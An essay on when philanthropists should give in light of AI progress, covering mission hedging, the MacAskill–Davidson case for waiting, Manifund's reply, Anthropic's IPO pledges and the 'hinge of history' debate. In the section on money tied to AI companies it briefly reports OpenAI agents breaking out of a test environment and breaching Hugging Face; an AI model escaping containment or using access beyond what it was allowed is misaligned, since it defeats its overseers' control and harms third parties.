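A donor who waits has to choose what to hold in the meantime. Mission-correlated investing means holding assets that pay most in the worlds where money is most needed. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea in a 2017 paper, *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. She showed that a foundation may do better to buy more shares in companies whose business it opposes than to avoid them, as foundations often do. These companies prosper when the harm grows, which gives the foundation more money to fight it. Roth Tran called this mission hedging. Hauke Hillebrandt brought the idea to the effective altruism movement in 2018. In 2022 Dickens modelled it under the broader name of mission-correlated investing and concluded that it justified only a modest share of a donor's portfolio.

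For a donor concerned with AI, the obvious investment is shares in AI companies. How well these shares work as a hedge depends on how likely fast progress is and on what money can do if it happens. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates more than 50%.

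With Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion, AI shares would return 1.2 times the original sum on average if they quadrupled in an explosion and halved otherwise. A broad fund that returned 1.2 times the original sum in either case would have the same average return. But if a dollar does 5 units of good during an explosion and 1 unit otherwise, each dollar invested in AI shares would do 4.4 units of good on average, and each dollar in the broad fund about 2.2.

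The advantage disappears if money is plentiful during the explosion. Suppose a dollar spent then does only 0.2 units of good, because many other holders of AI shares have become rich and started giving. The AI shares would then do about 0.56 units of good per dollar invested, and the broad fund about 1.0. Holding AI shares as a hedge therefore makes sense only if good projects will still be short of money when those shares are worth most.

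Buying AI shares might also speed up the technology the donor fears. An investor who joins a funding round gives the company money directly, but one who buys listed shares pays another investor.

### The weaknesses MacAskill and Davidson name

In the July episode, MacAskill and Davidson discuss how new money could crowd out a donor who waits. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion in charitable assets and could plausibly spend about 10% of that, or $40 billion, a year. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If most of that money also arrives during the explosion, a saved dollar will be one of a great many, and Manifund's reply centres on this point.

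Spending very large sums quickly could also attract grifters or distort a field. If $10 billion grew tenfold and the donor had one year to spend it, they would have to spend nearly $2 billion a week. A richer world may offer worse opportunities for giving, too.

MacAskill worries that the argument for waiting might fail if learning to give well at scale takes a series of real-world steps that no amount of AI labour can speed up. A donor learns whether a grant worked only after the organisation has had time to use it, and a crop trial takes a growing season however many AIs help to design it. In a separate paper, Davidson argues that shortages of training data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. If both are right, AI will advance rapidly while donors learn no faster than before, so donors would need to start practising with substantial sums now.

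Value drift is still a threat over a few years, though a smaller one than over centuries. If Dickens's estimate that 10% of individuals stop giving each year applied to rich donors, nearly a third would have stopped after three and a half years. Becoming a hundred times richer might make them more tempted to stop. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could bind themselves by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations whose constitutions limit what they may do. In October, MacAskill and Taylor went further and argued that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to others.

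In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill himself describes the danger of binding a charity too tightly. His example is a London charity for poor Scottish immigrants that has lasted four hundred years, although its purpose makes much less sense now. He calls this the "dead hand problem" and recommends aims flexible enough to survive change. If AI packs a century of change into a decade, a charity's constitution written in 2026 could go out of date within a few years, but one flexible enough to keep up would give trustees more freedom to drift from the charity's original purpose.

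### Waiting for years instead of generations

MacAskill now advises donors to invest, as patient philanthropists do, but for a different reason. Trammell's case for investing depends on other people's impatience and would hold in a world without AI, whereas MacAskill and Davidson's depends on a particular event that they expect soon. Because their horizon is short, they can avoid most of the worries about whether a fund will last. At Trammell's estimated failure rate of 0.5% a year, a fund has about a 22% chance of lasting 300 years and a 98% chance of lasting three and a half.

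Timing matters far more to donors who wait for the intelligence explosion than to a fund that plans to wait three centuries. The fund loses little if it spends a decade too late, but the donors could be a year late and find that the important decisions have already been made. The wait may also be long. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so if large donors held back until then, good projects would be short of money for fourteen years.

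MacAskill's reasoning has changed less than his forecast. In 2019 he wanted donors to pass money on to people in the future who would know more and have better opportunities. He now expects the same donors to be better placed to give in a few years, when they will have AI to help them.

The two views give opposite advice to small donors. In Trammell's model, a small donor among impatient ones gains most from patience. MacAskill and Davidson say the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One reason to agree is that a small gift can go entirely to the best project still short of money, without lowering the value of the next dollar. If large donors hold back, there will be more such projects. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman describes a couple who had given away half of what they earned since 2014, and explains why they drew on their savings to donate 81% in 2025.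 They believed they were in a critical window for AI, and that money spent now could help build organisations able to use the larger sums that people enriched by the boom would soon give.

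## The view that donors should give before new AI fortunes arrive

Jeff Kaufman, who works on an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, and his wife gave away 81% of their income in 2025. He explained part of their reasoning that December in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Many of Anthropic's employees share the outlook of effective altruism, and the company was reportedly considering a stock market listing that would let them sell their shares. Kaufman thought they might then give billions of dollars. The charities he most wanted to support could soon be short of experienced staff rather than money, so a gift would do far more good before the billions arrived than after.

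In his example, other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly, so that the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second half this year too would raise this year's budget by 9% and lower next year's by only 1%. In Trammell's spending model, if η is 1, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, the $200,000 does about nine times as much good this year as it would next year. A donor who waited would have to turn it into $2 million within twelve months to do as much good.

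Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake. He acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, its public listing could take a long time, and its employees might prefer other causes. At the time, the median forecast on a prediction market was that Anthropic would list in June 2027, and people were talking about a $300 billion valuation. Anthropic went public seven months before that date, at about five times that valuation.

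### How much money is coming, and when

The best-known estimate of the coming money is by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, she put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. Spending 10% of that a year would add about $37 billion to annual giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the funder known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, compares such a sum to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of what Americans give to charity each year. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

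Anthropic's part became easier to value on 18 November 2026, when the company priced its shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes where the giving would come from. At the listing price, her figures imply these sums:

| Source | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
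| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | They cannot sell most shares for up to 365 days |

The fund holds 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic matches the shares employees pledge, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. The founders' pledge is the largest sum and the least certain. Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the seven founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give.

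Little of this money can reach charities before the spring of 2027, and much of the founders' share could take until November. Until then, donors who already have cash face less competition. Berger told Asterisk's audience that they should probably spend faster until the new donors arrive, because fewer good projects may be short of money after that.

### Manifund's reply to MacAskill

In August 2026, Manifund argued against MacAskill and Davidson's advice to wait, mainly because new AI fortunes are expected. It recommends that a large donor give 30% to 50% of their budget before the end of 2029, rather than MacAskill's 5%. For a donor with $10 billion, that is roughly $900 million to $1.5 billion a year instead of $150 million. Both recommendations leave at least half the budget for later. The 50% figure matches the result of Trammell's model when η is 1 and opportunities are equally good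 before and during the intelligence explosion.

Manifund accepts that AI shares may rise tenfold but argues against waiting because most later donors already own them. In its simple model, a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the total. If the donor waits until that $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that new donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor will provide about 1% of the total.

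In this model the investment return largely cancels out. If every donor's holdings rise tenfold, each donor's share of the total stays the same, and only new donors dilute it. A high return helps only donors whose money grows faster than other donors' money, and recently the newcomers' money has grown faster. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based that figure on Anthropic's last private share price. At the listing price, weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

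Manifund's $100 billion a year is the top of Ransohoff's range, and it covers every cause. A billion dollars could be half of all funding only in a much narrower field, such as reducing the risks of AI, so the result depends on how much of the new money goes to that field. The table assumes that the donor's billion and the new donors' money both grow tenfold, while existing funders continue to give $1 billion a year. A donor who gives now provides 50% of the field's funding.

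| New money for the field each year, at today's share prices | Donor's share after waiting |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $37 billion | 3% |
| $3.7 billion | 21% |
| None | 91% |

On these assumptions, waiting raises the donor's share only if the field receives less than about $900 million a year in new money, which is between 2% and 3% of Ransohoff's $37 billion.

MacAskill can answer that the same share of funding will do more good later, when AI labour is cheap. If it did ten times as much good, a 5% share during the intelligence explosion would do as much as a 50% share now, and waiting would be better unless the same field received about $19 billion a year, half of Ransohoff's figure. The two sides could therefore agree on what a share of funding costs now and later but disagree about when to give, because they expect different things of AI labour and the new donors.

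Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was much harsher. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Manifund's post, he calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" and argues that saved money will matter little because either everyone will be dead, people will already have lost, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. He accepts that donors may hedge between possible futures, but objects that buying AI shares could speed up the danger. He leaves out the case MacAskill cares about most, in which humanity survives but has yet to decide what kind of future it will have. His argument is therefore much stronger for a donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe.

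Manifund also worries about who will be in charge when the saved money is spent. MacAskill suggests that a donor might eventually let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund replies that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and it wants donors to spend while people still have power. This objection is strongest for alignment research, because a donor would have to trust the AI before funding it to work out how to make AI trustworthy. It is weaker for work that people can check, such as finding flaws in software.

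Elections are a clearer case of an opportunity that expires, because a donor who waits until 2030 can't influence the 2028 election, however rich they have become. Manifund expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and probably much more in 2028, and it thinks having wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable.

### Building organisations that can use the money

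Early money also affects how much good later money can do. Manifund says organisations need time to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of staff and outsiders. Suppose an organisation can usefully double its budget each year but can't grow any faster. If it spends $1 million in 2026, it can use $8 million in 2029. An extra $1 million in 2026 would let it use $16 million in 2029, if donors pay for the growth in between. If money is plentiful by then, being able to use another $8 million may do more good than the extra million did directly.

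Some charities are already preparing for the new money. According to the Associated Press, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Many recipients have no phone, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain that can deliver far more phones. If donors funded such a supply chain only after the new money arrived, other gifts would be delayed while it was built.

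Manifund argues that donors also need practice, because the more they give now, the more past grants they can evaluate and learn from. It doubts that donors do well when they go quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones, and cites the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who did this. Manifund also thinks that most ordinary grants already count as the preparatory spending that MacAskill favours. If so, his reasoning supports spending well over 5%.

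Other advocates of early giving see a particular role for small donors. New foundations with billions to spend will at first lack the staff to start projects, so they will choose from existing organisations. A person who pays for a project's first year may therefore determine whether a large foundation can ever fund it. Individuals can also decide quickly, while large funders often take three to six months to respond to good projects.

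This argument is weaker if the main shortage is of people. Kaufman, who left a well-paid job at a technology company in 2022, sees many projects that mainly need someone dedicated to start them. The argument is also weaker if MacAskill and Davidson are right that AI will soon do most of a charity's work, because staff hired and trained in 2027 would then matter less. But AI may not shorten the time an organisation needs to earn officials' trust, even if it can write a good policy paper in an hour.

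### Whether the money will go to AI risk

The early signs are mixed. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue mostly inside the company and that the Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving. The company named AI's effects on the labour market as one possible use of the fund, and it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Its other commitments include $200 million for work on the labour market, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, where one of the first grants went to a toy programme run by the firefighters' union.

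Other causes are competing for the donors' attention. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series from the global development think tank CGD, recommends malaria bed nets and treatment for severe malnutrition, among other things. The Associated Press reports that at least one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient Giving's advice, partly because roughly half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions. But he also expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety. Even if only a small fraction of the total went there, a donor who waited would provide a smaller share of the field's funding.

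Kaufman's argument applies only to work that the new donors will support. If Anthropic's employees are likely to pay for interpretability research, a donor who cares about it should give now. If they will never pay for a campaign to halt AI development, money for that campaign will be as scarce in 2028 as it is today, so the coming wealth is no reason to hurry. A donor may still want to give before an election or a vote on a law, but that would be true even if no new money were coming.

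Political work is the most likely to stay short of money. Most existing funding for AI safety is tax-deductible, and American law limits how much of that money charities can spend on lobbying. The law also caps how much each person can give directly to a candidate, so a campaign may need many donors more than one rich one. A donor who expects to support global health later can give to AI safety now in return for another donor's promise to support global health once that second donor can sell their shares.

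### If the money comes late or never comes

In the Asterisk discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich said even rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% of their money a year in earlier waves of new wealth. At 1.5%, $400 billion would produce $6 billion a year instead of the $40 billion that a 10% rate implies. Reich also worries that advisers will steer Anthropic's employees towards donor-advised funds, where the money could sit for decades. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average, though Reich noted that the industry doesn't publish figures for each fund. But Reich thinks people who expect AGI within ten years have reason to give much faster than earlier donors did.

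If the new donors give slowly, the case for giving now becomes weaker in one way and stronger in another. Charities would still be short of money in 2028, so a dollar given then would be worth nearly as much as one given today. But if AGI arrived before the new donors had spent much, only people who already have money could pay for the work that has to be done beforehand.

The new money also depends on share prices. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. Canelakes reports an estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. At $87.64, the same shares were worth about $12 billion less.

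In Kaufman's example, the risk of a crash greatly reduces the advantage of giving now. If the charity is equally likely to receive $10 million or only $1 million next year, a small gift this year does 1.8 times as much good as one next year, instead of ten times. Giving now is still better, but a donor whose investment doubled in a year would do more good by waiting. Even a 10% chance that the new money never comes cuts the advantage roughly in half, from ten times to about five.

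In 2022 many effective altruists were planning around the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, which disappeared when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. The new wealth belongs to many more people, but most of it depends on two companies. An organisation that hires quickly in 2027 because it expects gifts may have to lay those people off in 2028.

A donor can prepare for that by keeping some money in assets that don't move with AI shares. This is the reverse of the case for holding AI shares as a hedge. Cash would be most useful after a crash, when other donors had lost much of their wealth and charities were closing programmes. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, donors would have more time, but if they fell because of a price war or high interest rates, the risks might be just as close, with less money to deal with them.

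### Money tied to AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant came mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. TNW points out that the next large donations will come from shares in the AI companies whose systems such organisations examine, so a fall in those shares would reduce funding for independent scrutiny.

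The donors' interests could also distort what charities do while the shares are high. Someone whose wealth is in Anthropic would lose money if governments paused AI development. Even if donors threaten no one, an organisation hoping for a grant may decide not to publish an argument for a pause, or a grantmaker who advises several donors may avoid recommending a group that would offend one of them. Outsiders may also dismiss an evaluator's findings if AI shareholders fund it.

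Some evidence suggests that AI money can support regulation. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan campaign for AI safeguards, although a company can favour safeguards that suit it. Moskovitz and Tuna dealt with their own conflict of interest by moving their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025, so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Some effective altruists want charities to disclose how much of their funding comes from people with large holdings in AI companies.

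The conflict of interest also gives some donors a reason to save some of their money. If most funding in 2028 comes from AI shareholders, money from people with no stake in the companies will still be scarce for evaluators and campaigners who need to be independent. Manifund's calculation treats all philanthropic money as interchangeable, so it understates what independent money could do later. But donors who followed the advice to hold AI shares while waiting would acquire the same conflict as other shareholders.

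## Whether a low prior probability can rule out a special present

Manifund and MacAskill disagree about when to spend, but both now expect the coming years to matter far more than most. MacAskill's earlier arguments, if sound, should make both of them doubt this. He argued that informal reasoning could not establish such an improbable claim, and that people's influence had been rising and would probably keep rising. Critics have responded to both arguments.

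### A prior that favours early times

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord agreed that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it, but he objected to the prior itself. MacAskill spreads the probability evenly over everyone who will ever live. Ord thinks it should fall as we look further ahead, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out in the 22nd century, or somebody locks in their values then, no later century can decide the future.

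Suppose the chance of such an event is 10% in every century that begins without one. The probability that it first happens is then 10% for the first century, 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third. Nobody knows the real chance, so Ord uses rules designed for that situation. Laplace's law of succession treats every value of the unknown chance as equally likely at the outset. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

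1/(n + 2)

Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near zero and one and gives 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 under the first rule and 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

Ord then counts lives instead of years. About one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is a far larger share of human experience than of human time. This gives a chance of about 5% or 2.5%, compared with the 1 in 100,000 in MacAskill's post. Another commenter suggested counting economic growth. If growth sped up tenfold, as it has three or four times before, one century could contain more growth than all of history so far.

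MacAskill replied that Ord's result depends on when the counting starts. Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of about one in five if the count starts at the industrial revolution, and about one in two million if it starts with the first mammals. Ord answered that counting lives reduces the problem, because so few people lived in the earliest periods. The choice between prehistoric dates then becomes unimportant, but the choice between the first humans and the industrial revolution still matters.

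MacAskill also showed that the probabilities don't sum to 1. Suppose that only three people will ever live. Laplace's rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If it isn't the first, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if it isn't the second, the third has a 1/4 chance. The total is 3/4, but it should be 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. The rule would also have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. And it gives a lock-in of fascist values the same probability as a lock-in of any values at all.

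Ord replied that he would use the rule only for events like extinction and lock-in, which rule out later ones, and would give each event its own starting probability. The missing quarter is then the chance that no lock-in happens during the three lives. But this means Ord and MacAskill are estimating different things. Ord's figure is the probability of a decisive event, which people could live through without being able to affect.

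The most damaging objection is that, under Ord's prior, we should have expected a decisive event long ago. The chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one was only 1 in 2,001 on Laplace's rule and about 1 in 80 on the Jeffreys prior. Ord acknowledged that this "reflects poorly on the prior". MacAskill suggested starting with several priors and using the historical record to decide between them, and Ord accepted that this might shrink or remove the effect.

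A rough calculation can start by giving equal weight to MacAskill's prior and the Jeffreys prior, counting lives. The Jeffreys prior implies about a one in eight chance that humanity would get this far without a decisive event, while MacAskill's implies near certainty. Since none has happened, the weight on the Jeffreys prior falls from a half to about a ninth, and the probability of a decisive event this century is about 0.3%. That is roughly a tenth of Ord's figure, but it is hundreds of times MacAskill's prior and within the range of 0.1% to 1% that MacAskill reached after weighing the evidence.

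Ord's more modest claim, that a reasonable person can't get a probability of one in many millions from the choice of prior alone, therefore holds. As Ord said, no one can get a high probability that way either. In the chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal "a red herring", because he thinks the reasons for expecting early people to be influential belong with the evidence and not in the prior. But if those reasons are good, they raise the final probability either way.

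### How quickly evidence can overcome a tiny prior

In 2020 Shlegeris argued that the surprising fact about us is how early we live. If a trillion trillion people will exist, the prior probability of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Everyone who expects such a future already believes they are that early, because of fossils, written history and the absence of people on other planets. If a tenth of those first 100 billion people are alive now, the prior probability of being in the most influential generation is only about a tenth of the probability of being so early. Someone who accepts that they live this early therefore can't reject the claim about influence just because its prior is tiny.

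Xu gives the everyday example of someone who asks for Xu's name and hears "Mark Xu". Beforehand, the odds against a stranger having that name are at least a million to one. Afterwards, the listener would probably bet at twenty to one that Xu's driving licence has the same name on it. Hearing the answer therefore gives a Bayes factor of 20 million, twice what MacAskill says the hinge claim needs. The factor is so large because people with other names almost never say that they are called Mark Xu.

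A reply titled *Weak Evidence is Common* points out that evidence this strong is common only where the prior is tiny and sources are mostly honest. Its counterexample is that if 12% of people aren't overconfident, you need evidence of about eight to one to believe that a particular person is one of them, and asking the person won't provide it. Fossils and dates are strong evidence, like someone telling you their name, because they would look completely different to someone living in the middle of a galactic civilisation. The feeling that one's own time is decisive is more like a person's opinion of their own judgement, since people also had it during the Reformation and both world wars. So Shlegeris is right that a tiny prior is no great obstacle in itself, but that doesn't make the arguments about lock-in strong.

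Shlegeris concluded instead that if being so early is very improbable, perhaps we are not early, either because humanity has a short future or because we live in a simulation. MacAskill thought it strange to put nearly all the weight on that explanation. We might also not be at the hinge because we can do little about the long run, know too little to choose well, or have mistaken values.

Shulman's comments on the 2019 post give reasons for expecting early people to have more influence. In a small population, each person or dollar is a larger share of the whole. And if the chance of extinction or permanent lock-in were 1 in 1,000 each year, one of them would almost certainly happen long before a million years had passed, leaving later people little to decide. The era of settling other galaxies would have billions of times as many people as the era of settling the solar system, so Shulman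 concluded that it could not plausibly offer more influence per unit of resources. MacAskill called these arguments powerful and said he should have included them. But he pointed out that if nobody can steer the long run until computers are the size of solar systems, earlier people have no influence, however few they are.

In the post, MacAskill had already raised the probability from 1 in 100,000 to between 0.1% and 1% because of general features of the present such as fast growth, which implies a Bayes factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. Lewis calculated that going from the chapter's figure of 1 in 100 million to 0.1% would take a factor of about 100,000. Lewis objected that these considerations are informal too, so if they can move the probability that far, MacAskill can't rule out in advance that informal arguments about AI could move it further. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At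 The Hinge Of History”?* also calls it a shame that the chapter gives no clear figures for where MacAskill starts and ends.

Once these general features are taken into account, the case for a hinge needs much less than a factor of ten million. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% takes a factor of about 110. Statisticians would still call evidence that strong decisive, and part of the case for AI rests on the same fast growth that MacAskill has already counted. Good evidence about a particular technology could still meet this demanding standard.

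### What happens if humanity may not last

Mogensen objects to the step from a huge expected number of future people to a tiny prior. Because Parfit thought humanity might not survive, Mogensen assumes only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, not that the actual number is. The prior is then larger than it would be if the actual number were sure to be astronomical.

Let N be the number of people who are alive now or will live later, counted in millions. If N were known to be n, the prior probability of being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since nobody knows N, we have to average over its possible values:

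prior = E(1/N)

Here E means the average weighted by probability. E(1/N) is not the same as 1/E(N), which averages the sizes first. Very large futures dominate the average of N, while very small ones dominate the average of 1/N.

In Mogensen's case there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. N is then 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes

0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1/77,000

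The other possibilities can only add to this probability. MacAskill's prior for a future of a trillion trillion people was one in a million trillion, so the new prior is at least 13 trillion times as large.

Mogensen credits William Kiely with raising similar points in the comments on the 2019 post. In Kiely's example, there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century, and otherwise it lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The prior that this century is the most influential one left is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 10.09%. Using the average length of about 900 centuries instead gives a prior of about 0.11%. That is too low, because if this century is the last one, it is automatically the most influential one left, so the prior can't be lower than the chance of extinction. MacAskill admitted, "I think I messed up this bit."

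The two corrected figures differ because Mogensen's prior is for a person and Kiely's is for a century. Even in the most decisive century, most people are not among the million most influential, so Mogensen's prior of 1 in 77,000 would still need a Bayes factor of about 8,500 to reach 10%. But a donor already has a good deal of evidence of being in that million, including having money to give and caring about the distant future when few others do. MacAskill accepted in the comments that this is another reason to revise the prior upwards.

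He did not think the correction saved the hinge claim, because he was concerned with worlds in which humanity has a long future. In those worlds every possible value of N is enormous, so E(1/N) is tiny again and MacAskill's arithmetic still holds.

Kiely replied that a donor can't assume a long future. If a threat this century will either end humanity or, once overcome, leave it able to survive for billions of years, then a generation that fails to act has a short future only because it failed, though it could have secured a long one. This seems right for anyone deciding whether to fund work against extinction, since the length of the future depends partly on that decision. Assuming a long future is more reasonable for a donor choosing between projects that would matter only if humanity survives.

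Ord faced the similar objection that, under his prior, a person is likely to be influential only if the future is short. He answered with the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule that there is an x% chance that we are among the first x% of people. Under this rule, a total population a thousand times the number of people so far has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, but it would contain a thousand times as many people to benefit. Each further tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected total, so work on survival remains valuable even if a long future is unlikely. Ord warned that this result may be brittle, because any firm upper limit on the population makes the expected total far smaller.

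Assuming a long future doesn't fully restore MacAskill's argument either. Anyone who assumes one must also accept that we live extremely early in it, and Shlegeris's point then removes most of the improbability. It remains uncertain whether influence peaks early, when populations are small and everything is still open, or later, when people know more, and counting future people can't settle the question.

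### Whether influence has been rising

MacAskill's second argument, that influence has grown and should keep growing, needs no prior. But Mogensen thinks it conflicts with the first, because it requires the present to be more influential than any earlier time. At least 100 billion people have lived already, so by MacAskill's own method the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill offers historical evidence to overcome that low prior, but he thinks defenders of the hinge claim can't overcome theirs. Mogensen adds that MacAskill says little to show that influence rose steadily through earlier periods, as opposed to being high now.

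It is also odd for later people to have more influence than earlier ones, since the past shapes the present and not the reverse. Mogensen thinks this can be true only because MacAskill's definition of influence doesn't count what earlier people achieved by investing in later ones.

Another difficulty is whose beliefs count. MacAskill defines influence by the good that a person *can* do in expectation, using our probabilities. Suppose a merchant in 1600 could have paid for trials of smallpox inoculation. By our probabilities, that spending would have done a great deal of good in expectation, so the merchant was influential. Ignorance only made the merchant less likely to choose it. Bad moral views likewise affect what people want to do, not how much good they could do. Yet ignorance and bad morals are MacAskill's main reasons for saying that people in 1600 had little influence.

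Mogensen suggests a fix, which he credits to a referee and Ben Eggleston. We can use the merchant's own beliefs to predict what the merchant would have chosen when trying to do the most good, then use our beliefs to judge the results. This fits what MacAskill seems to mean and fixes that part of the argument.

The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill seems to count changing people's values as spending, since he names it as one way that people in 1600 might have had influence, but he counts recruiting altruists as investment. A campaign against judicial torture could count as either, and if it is spending, people in 1600 may have had much more influence than MacAskill allows. Preventing extinction is just as hard to classify. One commenter on the 2019 post called it "the mother of all punting strategies", because it leaves every other problem to later people.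 Another replied that it also benefits all later generations directly, whereas saved money helps them mainly through whoever spends it at the right time.

Shulman disputed the historical evidence. He argued that someone who helped to found a field such as AI safety or population ethics would have achieved far more than someone who adds 1% to it now, so 1960 may have been a better time than today to work on the greatest risks. MacAskill largely conceded the point but doubted that he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. He cited a group of futurists who concentrated on nanotechnology in the late 1980s.

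Shlegeris accepted that influence might still be rising, and thought the year when somebody builds the first superintelligence would probably be more influential than 2020. But he argued that the rise can't go on for long, because if the risk of extinction keeps growing, humanity won't survive to have a long future. He thought the right response was to build a field that can act when the technology arrives, perhaps within decades, rather than to save for an unknown purpose in a distant century.

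The argument from rising influence therefore only weakly supports waiting. A donor who expects to know much more in ten years has a reason to wait, but without a clear definition of investment nobody can say how strong the trend has been.

### Comparing only the times that money can reach

Lewis objected that a donor can ignore times their money cannot reach. In response, MacAskill considered a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years. He warned against treating 1,000 years as a firm limit, because a fund that lasted longer might own a large share of the world, and even a small chance of that could be worth a great deal.

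The limit is probably still generous. At Trammell's estimated 0.5% yearly rate of loss, a fund has a 61% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Over 1,000 years, the prior is not especially low. If the most influential decade is equally likely to be any of the hundred starting with this one, the chance that it is this one is 1 in 100. A Bayes factor of 11 would raise that to 10%, and a factor of 99 would raise it to 50%. MacAskill's own prior is much lower because he calculates it for individual people, but a donor choosing when to spend is comparing dates.

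MacAskill's best reply is that the evidence for a special present is also weaker, because the general features that count most against the original prior may be just as true of the 2120s or the 2220s.

He added in the comments that even if influence is falling today, a donor might do better to wait, provided influence will rise again while the saved money is still available. Lewis, however, suggested that if the risk of extinction is 1% this century and 10% in the next, a donor should still spend somewhat more on this century's risk than those percentages alone would justify, because people must survive this century to deal with the next one's risk.

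The size of the future therefore matters much less to a donor than MacAskill's first argument implied. His point about the next few centuries still stands, so the case for spending this decade depends heavily on forecasts about AI.

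## How AI timelines should change the rate of spending

In Trammell's spending formula, a forecast about AI changes the discount rate. When η is 1, the share of capital a donor should spend each year equals the discount rate. With a return of 5% and a discount rate of 1%, that share is 1%. If the donor also sees a 10% chance each year that AGI will arrive and make money useless, the discount rate rises to 11%, and the donor should spend 11% a year.

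A $100 million fund would pay out $11 million in the first year instead of $1 million. It would earn about $5 million, so it would shrink by about 6% a year and hold $55 million after ten years. The donor keeps money back because there is a little over one chance in three that AGI would still not have arrived by then. A donor who knew that AGI was exactly ten years away would start at about the same rate, 10.5%, but would then spend a rising share of the remaining money each year and have none left at the end.

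The risk also reverses the effect of η. At a discount rate of 11%, a donor with an η of 0.5 should spend 17% a year, where without the risk they should never spend. A donor with an η of 2 should spend 8% instead of 3%. Once the discount rate exceeds the investment return, donors want to spend quickly, and fast-diminishing returns become a reason to slow down.

### If money keeps its use after AGI

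When η is 1, the donor estimates how many years' worth of opportunities, at today's quality, still lie ahead, and spends one year's share of the capital. With a discount rate of 11%, about nine years' worth lie ahead in expectation, so the donor spends about a ninth of the capital, or 11%, in a year.

If money can still do good after AGI, the donor has to count those opportunities too. Let h be the yearly chance of AGI, and let B be the number of years' worth of opportunities that the donor expects to find after it. Then

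share to spend each year = (δ + h)/(1 + h × B)

Here δ is again the 1% discount rate for everything other than AGI. If money stays as useful as it is now, B is 100, because a 1% yearly risk leaves an expected hundred years of opportunities.

| What money can do after AGI | B | Share to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11% |
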